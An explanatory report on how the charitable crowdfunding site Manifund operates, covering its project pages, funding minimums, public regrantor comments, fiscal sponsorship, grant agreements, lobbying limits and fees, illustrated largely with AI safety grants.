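# How Manifund's public project pages, comments and fiscal sponsorship work

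## What Manifund is and how a project page raises money

Manifund is a website where people raise money for charitable projects. Anyone can post a proposal or comment on one, and everyone can see how much money donors offer. The charity behind the site is legally named Manifold for Charity. It is a 501(c)(3), a US tax status that exempts it from tax and lets donors deduct their gifts, provided it uses its money for charitable purposes. Donors on Manifund therefore give to this charity, which then makes a grant to the project.

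By November 2026 Manifund had funded 520 projects with $18 million, an average of about $35,000 per project. Of that money, $5.64 million, a little under a third, went through regrantors, people who recommend grants from a budget that usually comes from other donors. The site lists a team of two: Austin Chen, cofounder and chief executive, and Caroline Ellison, who does research and operations. Manifund's regranting programme has supported AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, every year since 2023. The site also carries proposals in biosecurity, animal welfare, forecasting and global health.

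The charity began alongside Manifold Markets, a site Chen and others founded where users bet on future events. In early 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted to run a round of small forecasting grants through impact certificates, which are tradable shares in a charitable project. He asked Manifold for a site to run it on. In a comment on Manifund's launch announcement, Chen placed the request around February. In a funding application, Manifund said the work started in January and that it turned to regranting in May 2023.

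### The proposal

Manifund's instructions for applicants list ten usual causes, including technical AI safety and AI governance, but also allow any other public-benefit project that a 501(c)(3) may lawfully fund. Individuals and companies can receive grants, as well as charities.

The standard questions on the form cover a summary of the project, its goals and how the applicant will achieve them, how the money will be used, the team and its track record, the most likely causes and outcomes of failure, and the money raised in the last twelve months. Bentancour Garin answered all of them in *A Governed AI Research Platform for Cross-Domain Scientific Discovery*. For the last question, he reported $15,000 from family and friends and $50,000 in loans, which a donor would otherwise have to ask about. An AI safety proposal on Manifund from the summer of 2026 uses nearly the same headings.

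Applicants vary in how seriously they take the question about failure. Bentancour Garin wrote that even partial success would leave reusable frameworks and that the downside was limited. The summer 2026 applicants, who wanted to build an automated agent that searches AI models for bad behaviour, were more concrete. They thought a month's work would likely produce a few interesting demonstrations and a blog post, and said they would count that as something of a failure. Some applicants replace the standard headings with their own, so the questions seem to be a template rather than compulsory fields. Proposals go public before Manifund's staff have approved anything, so a project's presence on the site doesn't mean that anyone at Manifund has judged it worth funding.

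### Minimum, goal and deadline

Along with the text, the applicant sets a funding goal, a minimum and a closing date. The project gets money only if offers reach the minimum by the closing date. The goal is the full amount the applicant wants. Bentancour Garin set a minimum of $75,000, for an architecture and a prototype, and a goal of $200,000, for a complete system and trials across several scientific fields. The project had no offers fifteen days before its closing date of January 16, 2026.

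Manifund compares itself to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and it works much like it except in how it sets funding targets. A Kickstarter project has a single target and gets nothing if backers don't reach it. Manifund projects have a minimum they must raise to go ahead and a higher goal they may or may not reach.

A donor's offer is a conditional pledge. Manifund transfers the money only if the offers together reach the minimum, the staff approve the grant, and the applicant signs a grant agreement. Otherwise, Manifund returns the funds.

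The condition can change what a cautious donor is willing to do. AI Safety Camp is a remote programme in which newcomers to the field work in teams on research projects. For its 2025 fundraiser Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, laid out what each level of money would buy:

| Raised | What the organisers would do |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | No full programme, but help for 10 projects |
| $40,000 | A full edition with 25 projects |
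| $70,000 | A third organiser and 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Stipends and 40 projects |

AI Safety Camp had $6,000 toward its $15,000 minimum when it warned that the fundraiser would end on February 1 if it fell short. A donor commenting as Jason was puzzled that other funders were holding back, and took this as a possible bad sign. He offered $500 anyway because, he explained, his offer would take effect only if others together put up about thirty times as much, in which case their reluctance would worry him less. Without the minimum, he would have had to resolve that doubt before making an offer.

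The fundraiser passed its minimum and the page stayed open, and one supporter gave $5,500 most of a year after the early donors. At the latest count, it had collected $45,115 from 24 donations, which is enough for the 25-project edition but well short of any larger one. So a project that misses its goal keeps what it has raised, provided it has cleared the minimum.

Missing the minimum is much harsher, because the project loses the offers it already has. In late January 2024 AI Safety Camp had $7,000 in offers from five donors on Manifund, and needed another $21,000 to keep them from being "wiped out and returned". The organisers asked Manifund's staff for two more weeks, got them, and went on to raise $65,500 on the site for that edition. Staff can evidently extend the deadline, at least for applicants who ask.

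A high minimum protects donors from paying for half a project, but the organisers lose every offer if they don't reach it. A low minimum makes it easier to secure some money, though perhaps for a reduced project that nobody was very keen to fund. AI Safety Camp lowered its minimum from about $28,000 in early 2024, judging by the sums above, to $15,000 a year later, which was not enough for a full edition of the camp. *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's page for the next round, set a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000, with a closing date of March 6, 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, had promised to match donations up to $90,000, so reaching the goal would have given the organisers $180,000. A page's goal can therefore understate the project's budget, and donors have to read the text to find out.

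The goal also caps how much a project can raise, but it can be changed. In April 2026 Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group in Sydney, asked for $100,000 to keep its team together for two months. Joel Becker, a regrantor, recommended the full amount and urged the founder, Sean Peters, to ask for more. Chen offered to raise the goal for him, but Peters found that he could edit it himself. Becker then added another $50,000, the last of his budget.

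### Whose money it is

In the simplest case, a donor picks a project. Manifold for Charity defines a donor as someone who has already contributed to the charity and has suggested a project for it to direct the contribution to.

A donor who doesn't want to judge proposals can instead add money to the budget of a regrantor, a person who decides which projects to support. Donors can't veto a regrantor's grants because, according to Manifund's *Ways to give*, the extra coordination would take up everyone's time without making the grants much better. Donors can also give to the regranting programme as a whole and let Manifund set the budgets.

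A regrantor spends such a budget, and Manifund selects regrantors for their expertise. It took the model from the Future Fund, which ran a much larger version in 2022 as the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Manifund's first cohort had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each, and most of the money came from one anonymous donor, who gave $1.5 million. In 2025 the programme had 13 regrantors, who gave away $2 million.

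In 2026 Manifund began to admit self-funded regrantors, people with at least $50,000 of their own to give who want to choose the grants themselves. They act as both donor and regrantor, while Manifund still handles the contracts and payments.

One remaining difference is that a regrantor may write a proposal on behalf of someone who has not applied, whereas a donor can only back a proposal that an applicant has already posted. Regrantors can therefore look for projects themselves, and often they only need to ask someone to apply. For example, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher and regrantor, asked the research group Forethought to apply, and Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records a $200,000 grant on his recommendation in February 2026.

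The same pages also carry two variants of the basic scheme. The first is impact certificates. Manifund's *Impact certificates* explains that accredited investors bid in an auction for shares in a project, which goes ahead if the bids reach its minimum. A funder may later buy the shares if the work turns out well, but the investors can use their profits only for charity. The second is the matched community round, in which each participant receives a small sum to direct to projects, and the participants' choices determine how an additional pool is divided among them. In the round that Manifund opened in August 2024 for the effective altruism movement, each participant received $100 to $800, and the additional pool was $100,000.

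### Balances and pending offers

Before making an offer, a donor adds money to an account on the site. The money is then a contribution to Manifold for Charity, and the donor keeps only a say in where it goes. The account's public page shows a charity balance, which is the money the donor has not yet promised to anyone.

On Manifund's *Manifold Markets* page, for example, the total balance is $21,630, made up of a charity balance of $12,983, which is available for new offers, and $8,647 in pending offers. A separate cash balance is zero. Pending offers count toward the total because the projects have not yet received the money, but that money can't be used for new offers.

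In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai, which funds AI safety projects on the advice of named recommenders, deposited $285,000 in its Manifund account and another $715,000 six days later. Within three weeks it had given $557,800 of this to 18 projects. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page showed the remaining $442,200 as $202,550 in charity balance and $239,650 in eight pending offers of $10,000 to $50,000 each. One of these offers, for work on protecting DNA synthesis from misuse, had been open for at least eight days.

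This also suggests that when Manifund promises to return funds after a failed fundraiser, it means that the offer lapses and the money goes back into the donor's charity balance, where the donor can direct it to something else. The donor has little reason to expect the money back in a bank account, because it has already been given to the charity.

### One proposal, from first offer to minimum

In 2025 Asterisk, a quarterly magazine that had published a good deal on AI, wanted to train people who knew the subject but were not used to writing in public. Its *Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship* describes a programme in which each fellow would write three blog posts, attend two compulsory meetings a week, and get editing help and access to mentors. The magazine listed the project under technical AI safety, AI governance and global catastrophic risks. Asterisk said it came to Manifund because it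 wanted a wider set of donors, having relied mainly on Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, for earlier programmes.

Asterisk budgeted $40,000 for a contractor to develop and run the programme for ten weeks, and $30,000 for the fellows' stipends. It therefore set the minimum on the page at $40,000, without which nobody could run the fellowship, and the goal at $70,000, which would also cover the stipends. The closing date was June 21, 2025.

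Chen made the first offer, $10,000 from his regranting budget, and said he hoped others would join. His offer covered a quarter of the minimum. If the closing date had passed with no further offers, Asterisk would have received nothing and Chen could have spent the $10,000 elsewhere. A copy on Manifund's test site shows the page at this stage, with $10,000 raised from one offer and all three requirements (signature, minimum, approval) still listed at the top.

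Nanda then gave $60,000, which raised the total from $10,000 past the minimum to the $70,000 goal. He had discussed the plans with Clara, who was to run the fellowship for the magazine, and wrote in a comment to Asterisk Magazine that he was "excited to fully fund this". Manifund dates both grants to June 2025, and its *Asterisk Magazine* page lists them as separate project donations.

The fellowship had two donors, both of them regrantors. They offered $70,000, above the $40,000 minimum, which met the only requirement that depended on donors. Asterisk still had to sign the agreement, and Manifund's staff had to approve the grant.

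## What the public comments do

Nanda explained his $60,000 for the blogging fellowship in a comment on its page. He told Asterisk Magazine that the project had "fallen through the cracks" of existing funding, so he saw no adverse selection in paying for it. Adverse selection is the risk that a project still looking for money is one that better-informed funders have already turned down. Jason had the same worry about AI Safety Camp. Nanda seems to have meant that other funders had overlooked the fellowship rather than rejected it. He gave no evidence for that, but Asterisk did have a reason to look for money that didn't imply rejection, since it wanted a wider set of donors.

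His other reasons are easier to assess. He had run demanding online programmes himself and thought Clara's plans for keeping fellows engaged were sound. He also knew several people he wanted to see writing more, and they had told him they were keen to take part, which a donor could not have learned from the proposal.

### Reasons, and grants without them

When Manifund launched in 2023, it said regrantors would explain each grant in writing. Some early write-ups followed a form with four headings: points in favour, reservations, how the donor settled on the amount, and conflicts of interest. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used this form when he backed an independent researcher named Lawrence. Under reservations, he wrote that independent work without a mentor doesn't have a great record, and that not much might come of the grant beyond keeping Lawrence learning.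 Recent comments tend to be less structured, and some are very short. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, wrote, "I think this is a reasonable project".

Some regrants seem to have no reasons at all. Manifund's list of grants from spring 2025 to mid-2026 prints each regrantor's reasoning beside the eight largest projects. It shows 25 pairings of a regrantor with a project, and six of them have no text:

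| Regrantor | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lauren Mangla | Acausal research and interventions | $30,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | Forethought | $10,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | Acausal research and interventions | $10,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | Apart Research | $10,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | Forethought | $5,000 |
| Nuño Sempere | Apart Research | $50 |

These grants come to about 6% of the $1.1 million that regrantors gave to the eight projects. The missing reasons hardly matter for Forethought, because Nanda and two others explained much larger grants. They matter more for the acausal research project, where half of the $80,000 came without published reasons. That project studies how AI systems might take account of agents they have no contact with. The other half of its money came from Thomas Larsen, who wrote that he had asked several people he trusted and heard only good things.

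### Questions, conflicts, warnings and reports

Comments also let a regrantor question an applicant in front of other donors. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, asked one applicant how much money the project had, how long it would last and where else they had applied. He asked another whether three sets of authors had agreed to let the applicant adapt their work for video. Kidd thought investors would pay for the tool a third applicant wanted to build, so he asked why that applicant needed Manifund and named similar companies.

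Disclosures of conflicts are more uneven. On the page for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue, Manifund's list records notes from two of the four regrantors. Mangla, who gave $50,000, disclosed that she worked at the AI Futures Project and that it had been working with Lightcone on new projects. Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, attached a conflict-of-interest note to his $10,000 grant. When Chen recommended $1,500 for Rachel Shu's attempt to build a company run by AI, he wrote that he had worked closely with her and that she had been his housemate for a time.

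Kidd made the most thorough disclosure when he helped pay for a study of the impact of AI safety organisations. He said he directed one such organisation, sat on the board of another and advised several more. He added that his future as a regrantor probably depended on how well his grants turned out, which gave him a stake in the findings. He therefore funded only part of the study and asked its author to publish the key results in a database where others could check them.

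Disclosure matters a lot here because a conflict of interest doesn't bar a grant. Manifund even lets regrantors fund their own projects, though its staff review those more closely.

Warnings often come from people who are giving money anyway. Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which helps academics from other fields move into AI safety, and warned in a comment that a shift toward mainstream research would be a mistake. He then reposted the comment as *Why I funded PIBBSS* on a discussion forum where more people would see it. Tassilo Neubauer, a small donor, gave 10% of what he had earned so far at a new job toward one researcher's salary. He said his only hesitation was whether interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models, also helps make them more powerful. Doubts like these are useful to other donors, but people who decided against giving have less reason to write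 anything.

Recipients post progress reports on the same pages. One of the franker ones, *Final update and close-out* (2026), covers the second Manifund project by Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus had asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. It reported that it never built its proposed detector for hidden triggers in AI models and never began its planned work on a way to bypass models' safeguards. The report came more than a year after the funded work had stopped, too late to help donors decide whether to give again.

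In July 2023 Manifund also began letting users vote proposals up or down, to help its staff and regrantors choose which applications to read first. The feature probably still exists, since a 2025 copy of the Asterisk Magazine proposal has an unlabeled "3" above its title that looks like a vote tally. Votes don't count toward the minimum or release any money.

### The thread on Timaeus's first proposal

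Timaeus began as a proposal that Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues posted on Manifund in 2023. They wanted six months to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. This research looks at how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains, especially during abrupt changes. They had no other funding yet but had sent similar requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another funder.

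Four regrantors gave a total of $143,200. In its 2026 description of the thread, Manifund said that Hubinger funded the project and that Rachel Weinberg and Kidd then added money on the strength of his endorsement. But according to Manifund's 2023 newsletter, Weinberg, who was building the site, was already excited about the project and offered to add 10% to other regrantors' money, and Hubinger accepted. The newsletter is better evidence on this point because Chen wrote it at the time. Still, a matching offer leaves the main judgment to whoever accepts it, and Weinberg had said publicly that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker.

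Kidd's comment shows more clearly what he took from Hubinger and what he added. He cited Hubinger's "recent regrant" as a sign that Hubinger still believed in Hoogland's research. Kidd also thought Hoogland had done impressive work and taken criticism well as a scholar at MATS, and he had recently met Daniel Murfet, the mathematician on the team. The applicants had told him they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. Hoogland had put the cost of a paper at $40,000, so Kidd gave $20,000 and invited others to fund the other half.

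He added little about the research itself. He had read several of the team's posts and watched their talks, but wrote that he still didn't "entirely grasp the research direction".

Kidd's knowledge of Hoogland also overlapped with Hubinger's. Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, explains in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025) that Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, the programme Kidd helped run. Richardson treats this as regranting at its best, because donors benefited from what Hubinger knew privately. That seems right about the first grant. But Hubinger and Kidd's support amounted to roughly one vote for the research and two overlapping ones for Hoogland, so anyone who counted them as two independent votes for developmental interpretability would have been overcounting.

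The funding depended less on the later comments than the thread might suggest. Hubinger and Weinberg gave about $113,000, nearly four-fifths of the total, while Kidd gave $20,000 and Marcus Abramovitch gave $10,000. A donor who wanted a second opinion on the science would have done better to look to Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, two AI safety researchers who, according to Richardson, also endorsed the agenda.

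### The case for publicity

Manifund chose early on to publish nearly everything. Its 2023 *OpenPhil Grant Application* argues that this makes funding more trustworthy, shows applicants what funders want, and lets new grantmakers build a record that others can inspect. At launch, staff also expected useful public feedback. Later they put more weight on helping other funders, who can see which projects have money and fund those that still need it.

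Hoogland's experience supports the claim about other funders. He told Richardson he was "pretty sure" that the public backing helped significantly to win later money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got that money anyway, and the team had already asked the fund for money before any regrantor gave. The early grant more clearly helped with timing, since Hoogland said it let the team start months sooner.

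In a smaller case that is easier to trace, the researcher Gavin Leech sought money in 2024 to update his survey of AI safety research. Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000 between them. Richardson reports that Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy then learned of the proposal from a forum post by Manifund, and the foundation added $5,000. Publicity did inform another funder here, but through the forum post, and the comments on the project page may have played no part.

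Publicity can also give funders a reason to wait. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* criticizes "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back, hoping another will pay. Showing everyone the current offers makes it easier to hold back.

The public list lets anyone see who backed what, and Manifund uses that history. *Who we'd like as regrantors* cites Nanda's and Hubinger's past grants. But past grants show good judgment only once the results are known, and Manifund has not always waited for them. In the newsletter that announced the Timaeus grant, Manifund also raised Hubinger's and Abramovitch's budgets by $50,000 each for their "excellent regrants". The programme was only weeks old, so Manifund was rewarding choices that looked good at the time.

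There is little evidence about how often outside concerns stop a grant. In 2024 Chen told a prospective donor that Manifund had paused two of about 160 grants because of concerns other people had raised. This appears to be the only such count Manifund has published, although the site has funded hundreds of projects since. Chen didn't describe the concerns or say whether the money was eventually paid. The pauses show that an outsider can stop a payment, at least temporarily, but a donor can't tell from the count whether the other grants were sound or whether nobody had looked at them closely. The pauses were also part of the staff's check that a grant is legitimate, which is separate from whether the project is a good idea.

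Applicants can learn from the comments, though those who receive none learn much less. Kidd advised Catalyze, which wanted to help people start AI safety organisations, to recruit an adviser with grantmaking experience and to run a small trial first. He told another applicant, the Center for AI Safety, that he liked its work but would first look for projects that large funders were less likely to cover. Comments like the second are rarer in his history, where almost all the long explanations accompany a grant.

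### Objections and the replies

The launch post drew objections within days, and the first was about privacy. A commenter named Ozzie thought some information should be visible only to donors, and gave the example of a grant for medical expenses. Chen replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private, except perhaps dangerous technical knowledge. He put the chance that Manifund would change course within a year at about 30%. Another commenter pointed out that public pages expose applicants with rare names more than someone called John Smith, because they are easier to find in a search, and suggested making the pages harder to find by name.

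Manifund recommended that people with sensitive requests apply to other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy. This protects applicants whom those funders would support anyway, but does little for the applicants larger funders miss, whom regranting is supposed to reach. Manifund kept the policy, and in 2026 it still described public information about grants as a public good.

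Candid comments also have drawbacks. Under the same launch post, an anonymous user objected that Weinberg had a $50,000 budget to give away, little experience and a relationship with Chen, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Chen answered that the two had recently married, that an advisory board had agreed to Weinberg's hiring, and that they both held budgets so they could test the site by using it. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad but defended the decision, because making grants herself had helped her improve the site. Other users found the criticism hurtful, and one suggested gentler wording, for which Chen thanked her. The complaint revealed a conflict of interest that the launch post had left out, but it also embarrassed Weinberg in public.

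A week later a reader challenged Chen for calling Holly Elmore's record "stellar" in Manifund's newsletter. Elmore was raising money to campaign for a pause in AI development. One user found the challenge needlessly aggressive and Chen called it a weird nitpick, but Elmore said she wasn't offended and partly agreed with it. She thought it was important to question flattering descriptions when money is at stake. Another reader said hype made him less likely to fund a project. Few applicants would be as relaxed about such a challenge, and a commenter can't know in advance which ones will be.

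Publishing reasons also takes time. In the same newsletter, Chen reported that regrantors had committed only about $70,000 across six large grants, and listed slow write-ups among the likely causes. In response, Manifund set up an online evening for regrantors to work on their write-ups together.

Some information can't go on a public page. On Manifund's proposal form, Hoogland and his colleagues wrote that their project might do harm by speeding up AI capabilities, but they declined to say how. They considered the risk quite low for the next year, were less confident after that, and included a confidential assessment of it in their plan. A small donor reading the page could not check their reasoning.

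## Fiscal sponsorship, the grant agreement and payment

Once offers reach a project's minimum, the applicant can sign the grant agreement, but payment isn't yet guaranteed. The donors have already given the money to Manifold for Charity, which still has to decide whether to make the grant. Under clause 1.5 of Manifund's August 2026 *Grant Agreement* with a women's development group in Buea, Cameroon, the charity "has not yet decided to give this grant". It may refuse to pay even after the group has signed, if the project doesn't fit its mission.

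The charity needs that freedom to act as a fiscal sponsor. In fiscal sponsorship, a tax-exempt charity receives gifts for a project that lacks that status and takes legal responsibility for how the project uses them. Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* describes two common forms. Under Model A, the project is part of the sponsor and has no separate legal existence. Under Model C, the project belongs to a separate person or organisation, and the sponsor makes grants to it. The sponsor has to control the money in both forms. If a foundation requires the sponsor to pass its grant on, the sponsor is only a conduit, and the foundation has in substance paid the recipient directly.

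Manifund's arrangement resembles Model C. *Work at Manifund or Mox* (Carol N, 2026) lists fiscal sponsorship for grantees among Manifund's services, and the recipients work in their own names. Fundraising fits the model less well, because applicants write the appeal and answer donors' questions, whereas Nonprofit Law Blog warns that under Model C only the sponsor's authorised agents should raise money for the project. Manifund would presumably reply that donors give to the charity first and only then suggest a project, which the charity can turn down.

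Unlike a fiscal sponsor, a payment processor moves money on the donor's instruction and doesn't have to decide whether the purpose is charitable. A Manifund balance is much more like a donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account whose holder has already taken the tax deduction and recommends gifts from it. But most DAFs pay only established charities, so Manifund pitches itself to donors who want to fund travel, a career change or an independent researcher, since those recipients would otherwise have to find a sponsor themselves. The grant agreement rules out any employment, agency or partnership relationship between the recipient and the charity.

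### From the minimum to the bank account

The applicant signs the grant agreement first. According to Manifold for Charity, staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. If they approve it, someone countersigns for the charity and states the public benefit.

In March 2026, Chen countersigned Manifund's *Grant Agreement* for Seer, a software library for interpretability research with AI agents, on the same day its developer signed. He gave the public benefit as "AI safety (technical/scientific research)". The completed agreement has no clause 1.5, but Manifund's *Grant Agreement* for another individual, who had still not signed in July, includes it. Manifund may have added the clause between March and July, or the site may remove it once the charity has decided and the wording is no longer true.

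The money then appears in the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it. For example, one US researcher needed help with visa fees to take a temporary role at the British government's AI safety institute. The researcher's account shows a $3,000 project donation and a $3,000 withdrawal.

Manifund pays by wire or by ACH, the system for transfers between US bank accounts. If the usual methods fail, the recipient has to help find another. Bank and currency charges come out of the grant, so a recipient abroad may get slightly less than the page shows.

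Manifund advertises that it turns grants around in days rather than weeks. But in undated notes on a plan to handle payments for EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, Manifund expected about two weeks between EA Funds sending the money and the recipient having it in the bank. That estimate included an extra transfer into Manifund, so it probably overstates the wait when a donor's money is already at Manifund.

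Some grants go to another fiscal sponsor first. Kindora's *Manifold for Charity*, a summary of the charity's grants, lists $144,650 to the fiscal sponsor Ashgro for Timaeus's first project and $57,367 for AI Safety Camp. Donors' money therefore passed through two charities before reaching either team.

### What the recipient agrees to

Recipients may spend the grant only on the named project, and they need the charity's written consent for any substantive change. The project must serve a charitable, scientific, educational or similar purpose that US tax law recognises. Recipients may not use the money to campaign for or against a candidate for public office or to give anyone an improper private benefit.

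Recipients must submit a progress report every six months if the charity asks for one, and a final report when the project ends. In the version of the agreement for individuals, though, the grant runs until the recipient marks the project as complete, so a project can stay open long after the work has stopped, as Timaeus's second project did.

Recipients must return whatever they haven't spent by the end of the grant. The charity can also suspend payment or demand money back if a recipient misuses the grant, misleads the charity, breaks the law or stops work. If the only problem is poor progress, it can recover only the unspent balance, so a researcher whose idea fails doesn't have to repay the money for months already worked.

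The grant is a maximum sum, which the charity will pay only as far as it has funds available. The recipient covers any tax and must compensate the charity for claims arising from how the recipient runs the project. The recipient also gives the charity an irrevocable, worldwide licence to publish any research the grant pays for. The licence isn't exclusive, so the recipient can still publish elsewhere.

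Organisations now sign a somewhat stricter version than individuals:

| Matter | Individual, July 2026 | Organisation, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending records | No explicit duty | Must keep adequate records and show them on reasonable request |
| Authority | Recipient signs personally | Signatory guarantees the power to bind the organisation |
| Work through others | No specific clause | Organisation remains responsible and reports major changes |
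| Tax | Grant may count as personal income | Organisation supplies any US tax forms the charity needs |

The option to sign on the site for an organisation seems fairly new. Manifund explained on an older agreement page that organisations signed elsewhere, as did recipients who needed modified terms or wanted to stay anonymous on the site. Manifund therefore makes at least some exceptions to its preference for publicity.

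### What the staff check

Chen described the checks most fully in 2024, to a prospective donor who had noticed several small, unfamiliar African animal-welfare groups on the site. He said staff read the proposal to see whether it qualified as charitable and briefly searched online for the recipient, including on LinkedIn. For grants of about $10,000 or more, the donors or regrantors usually gave staff extra confidence. When the donor asked whether Manifund would catch an applicant who falsely claimed a Yale law degree, Chen said he might well miss it, though he would be less likely to on a large grant.

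He left donors and regrantors to judge each project's merits, but responsibility for checking legitimacy is harder to divide. A donor may assume that Manifund has verified the applicant, while Manifund is reassured by the donor's support. Warnings from outsiders help only if one of them happens to know about a problem.

Staff may have little in writing about a project. In the Seer agreement, for example, Manifund saved the project description as it stood at signing, because the creator could edit the page later. The saved description has one sentence about the library, and the other five standard questions are blank. Chen may have known the work from elsewhere, but a donor could not have judged the budget or the developer's record from the page.

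Chen also said that Manifund takes expenditure responsibility for its grants, and pointed to the grant agreement and recipients' status updates. Expenditure responsibility is a formal procedure that private foundations must follow when they give to organisations that aren't public charities. The foundation vets the recipient, gets a written commitment on how it will use the money, collects reports on the spending and reports the grant to the tax authority. Manifold for Charity is a public charity, so Chen may have meant that it follows a similar but less complete procedure. The agreement requires progress reports only on request, so oversight of the spending depends largely on whether staff ask for them.

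In undated working notes, Manifund copied out warnings that a US charity can endanger its tax exemption by sending money to individuals overseas without documents that prove a charitable use. Staff already considered whether each grant was charitable, but Manifund concluded in the notes that they also had to write down why, and that foreign recipients had to track their spending. Later agreements include a public-benefit line to record the charitable reason. The Cameroon agreement has a records clause that covers spending by organisations, but the July 2026 agreement for individuals still has no such clause.

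Outsiders can check only part of the charity's spending through tax filings. Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc* lists 24 grants worth $1.6 million from the charity's 2024 filing, while Siviq, another site that compiles such filings, reports total expenses of $3.41 million that year. The 24 grants all appear to have gone to recipients in the United States, so the remaining expenses probably include grants to individuals and foreign groups as well as running costs.

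### Lobbying

A 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates, but it may spend a limited amount on lobbying (trying to influence legislation). In July 2023 Manifund was still working out how much of Holly Elmore's campaign for a pause in AI development it could fund under these rules, and she opened a separate GoFundMe in the meantime. Manifund later listed a grant of about $5,300 to her on the recommendation of Chen and Becker. Arguing in public for a pause doesn't generally count as lobbying unless it concerns specific legislation, which may be why Manifund could pay for some of her work.

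In 2025, Starr asked for $100,000 in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*. The network lobbies Congress for safeguards against artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors normally get no charitable deduction. About 65% of the budget was for core staff and 20% for outside lobbying firms. Richardson gave the full amount, and the page lists the project as an active grant.

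A charity can make such a grant if its total lobbying stays within the legal limit. Manifold for Charity uses the expenditure test, which allows lobbying equal to 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million in lobbying. At the 2024 level of spending, the limit would be about $320,000, so the charity could make at most three grants like this one in a year.

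Despite that limit, the agreements from March, July and August 2026 have no clause banning lobbying. Manifold for Charity says in its description of its process that recipients promise not to lobby in "almost all cases", and that it removes the clause only in rare ones. Seer and the Cameroonian group's technology project for rural women don't seem to be rare exceptions.

Manifund doesn't explain the difference. Most likely it dropped the clause from its standard agreement and never updated the description. The agreements still forbid anything "inconsistent with Section 501(c)(3)", but that is a weaker restriction because the section permits some lobbying. Without an explicit promise from each recipient, staff have to track lobbying across all their grants.

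### Investments and loans

Charitable money can also go to companies if it serves a charitable purpose. Manifund argues that 501(c)(3)s can buy services from companies and invest in them, and it has arranged several such deals. Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF, a pooled fund for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, structured a $400,000 investment in Equistamp, a $350,000 investment in Seldon and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch. According to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, the fund has provided $4.6 million to 46 projects since 2024.

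Equistamp received its money through a SAFE, a contract that gives an investor shares later in return for cash now. In a comment on Manifund's *Operating capital for AI safety evaluation infrastructure*, one of the founders wrote that the company would have preferred a loan, but that US banks had refused to lend because his cofounder was a British citizen.

The charity owns the equity, and no donor or regrantor can keep the gain. Manifund's general policy is to return the proceeds of a sale or a repaid loan to the regrantor's account on the site, where they can fund another project. Investing seems better than making a grant when a company might become valuable, because a grant would leave the whole gain with the company's owners. But shares in a young company can't fund another project until somebody buys them.

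Manifund has also arranged a $10,000 purchase agreement for three long essays from The New Critic. In this kind of deal the donor pays for a defined piece of work, so there is no equity to manage.

### What the 5% fee applies to

Manifund's descriptions of its fee are not quite consistent. On its donation page, Manifund says it may use up to 5% of money given for general regranting, then refers more broadly to a 5% cut of donations. In autumn 2026, Austin Chen described it as an operations fee "when we match projects and donors". The stated reason for charging a fee instead of raising money separately is to test whether donors find the service worth its cost.

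The accounts suggest that Manifund doesn't deduct 5% from every gift. The $1 million that grantmaking.ai deposited in the summer of 2026 exactly equals the sum of its grants and remaining balance. The researcher with the visa costs withdrew the full $3,000. Four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,200, slightly less than the payment to Ashgro that Kindora lists. Manifund may have waived the fee in these cases or collected it separately, so donors may want to ask how the fee applies before giving.

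Even at the full 5%, Manifund's fee is fairly low. OpenGrants' *What is fiscal sponsorship and when do you need it?* gives average fees of 7% for Model C sponsors and 12% for Model A sponsors, which take on the project itself. Private grants could cost more. In the EA Funds discussions, Manifund floated 30% for a fully private grant and about 10% for a public one that omitted the recipient's name, but EA Funds thought 30% seemed very high.

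### Who holds the money

In the working notes that discuss foreign payments, staff described the charity's money as "one big pot", with a table of transactions showing what belonged to which purpose. They thought this basically worked for Manifund but would need improvement before they could look after another organisation's funds. Chen and Carol (2026), in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, report that a new reconciliation tool found several misregistered transactions in the table, in the five to six figures. They don't say that any money was missing.

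In autumn 2026 Chen estimated the charity's assets at $6 million to $8 million, nearly all of it assigned to donors' accounts or to projects such as the Frame Fellowship, Manifund's programme for video creators. Only about $400,000 was unrestricted, enough for three to six months of Manifund's own operations.

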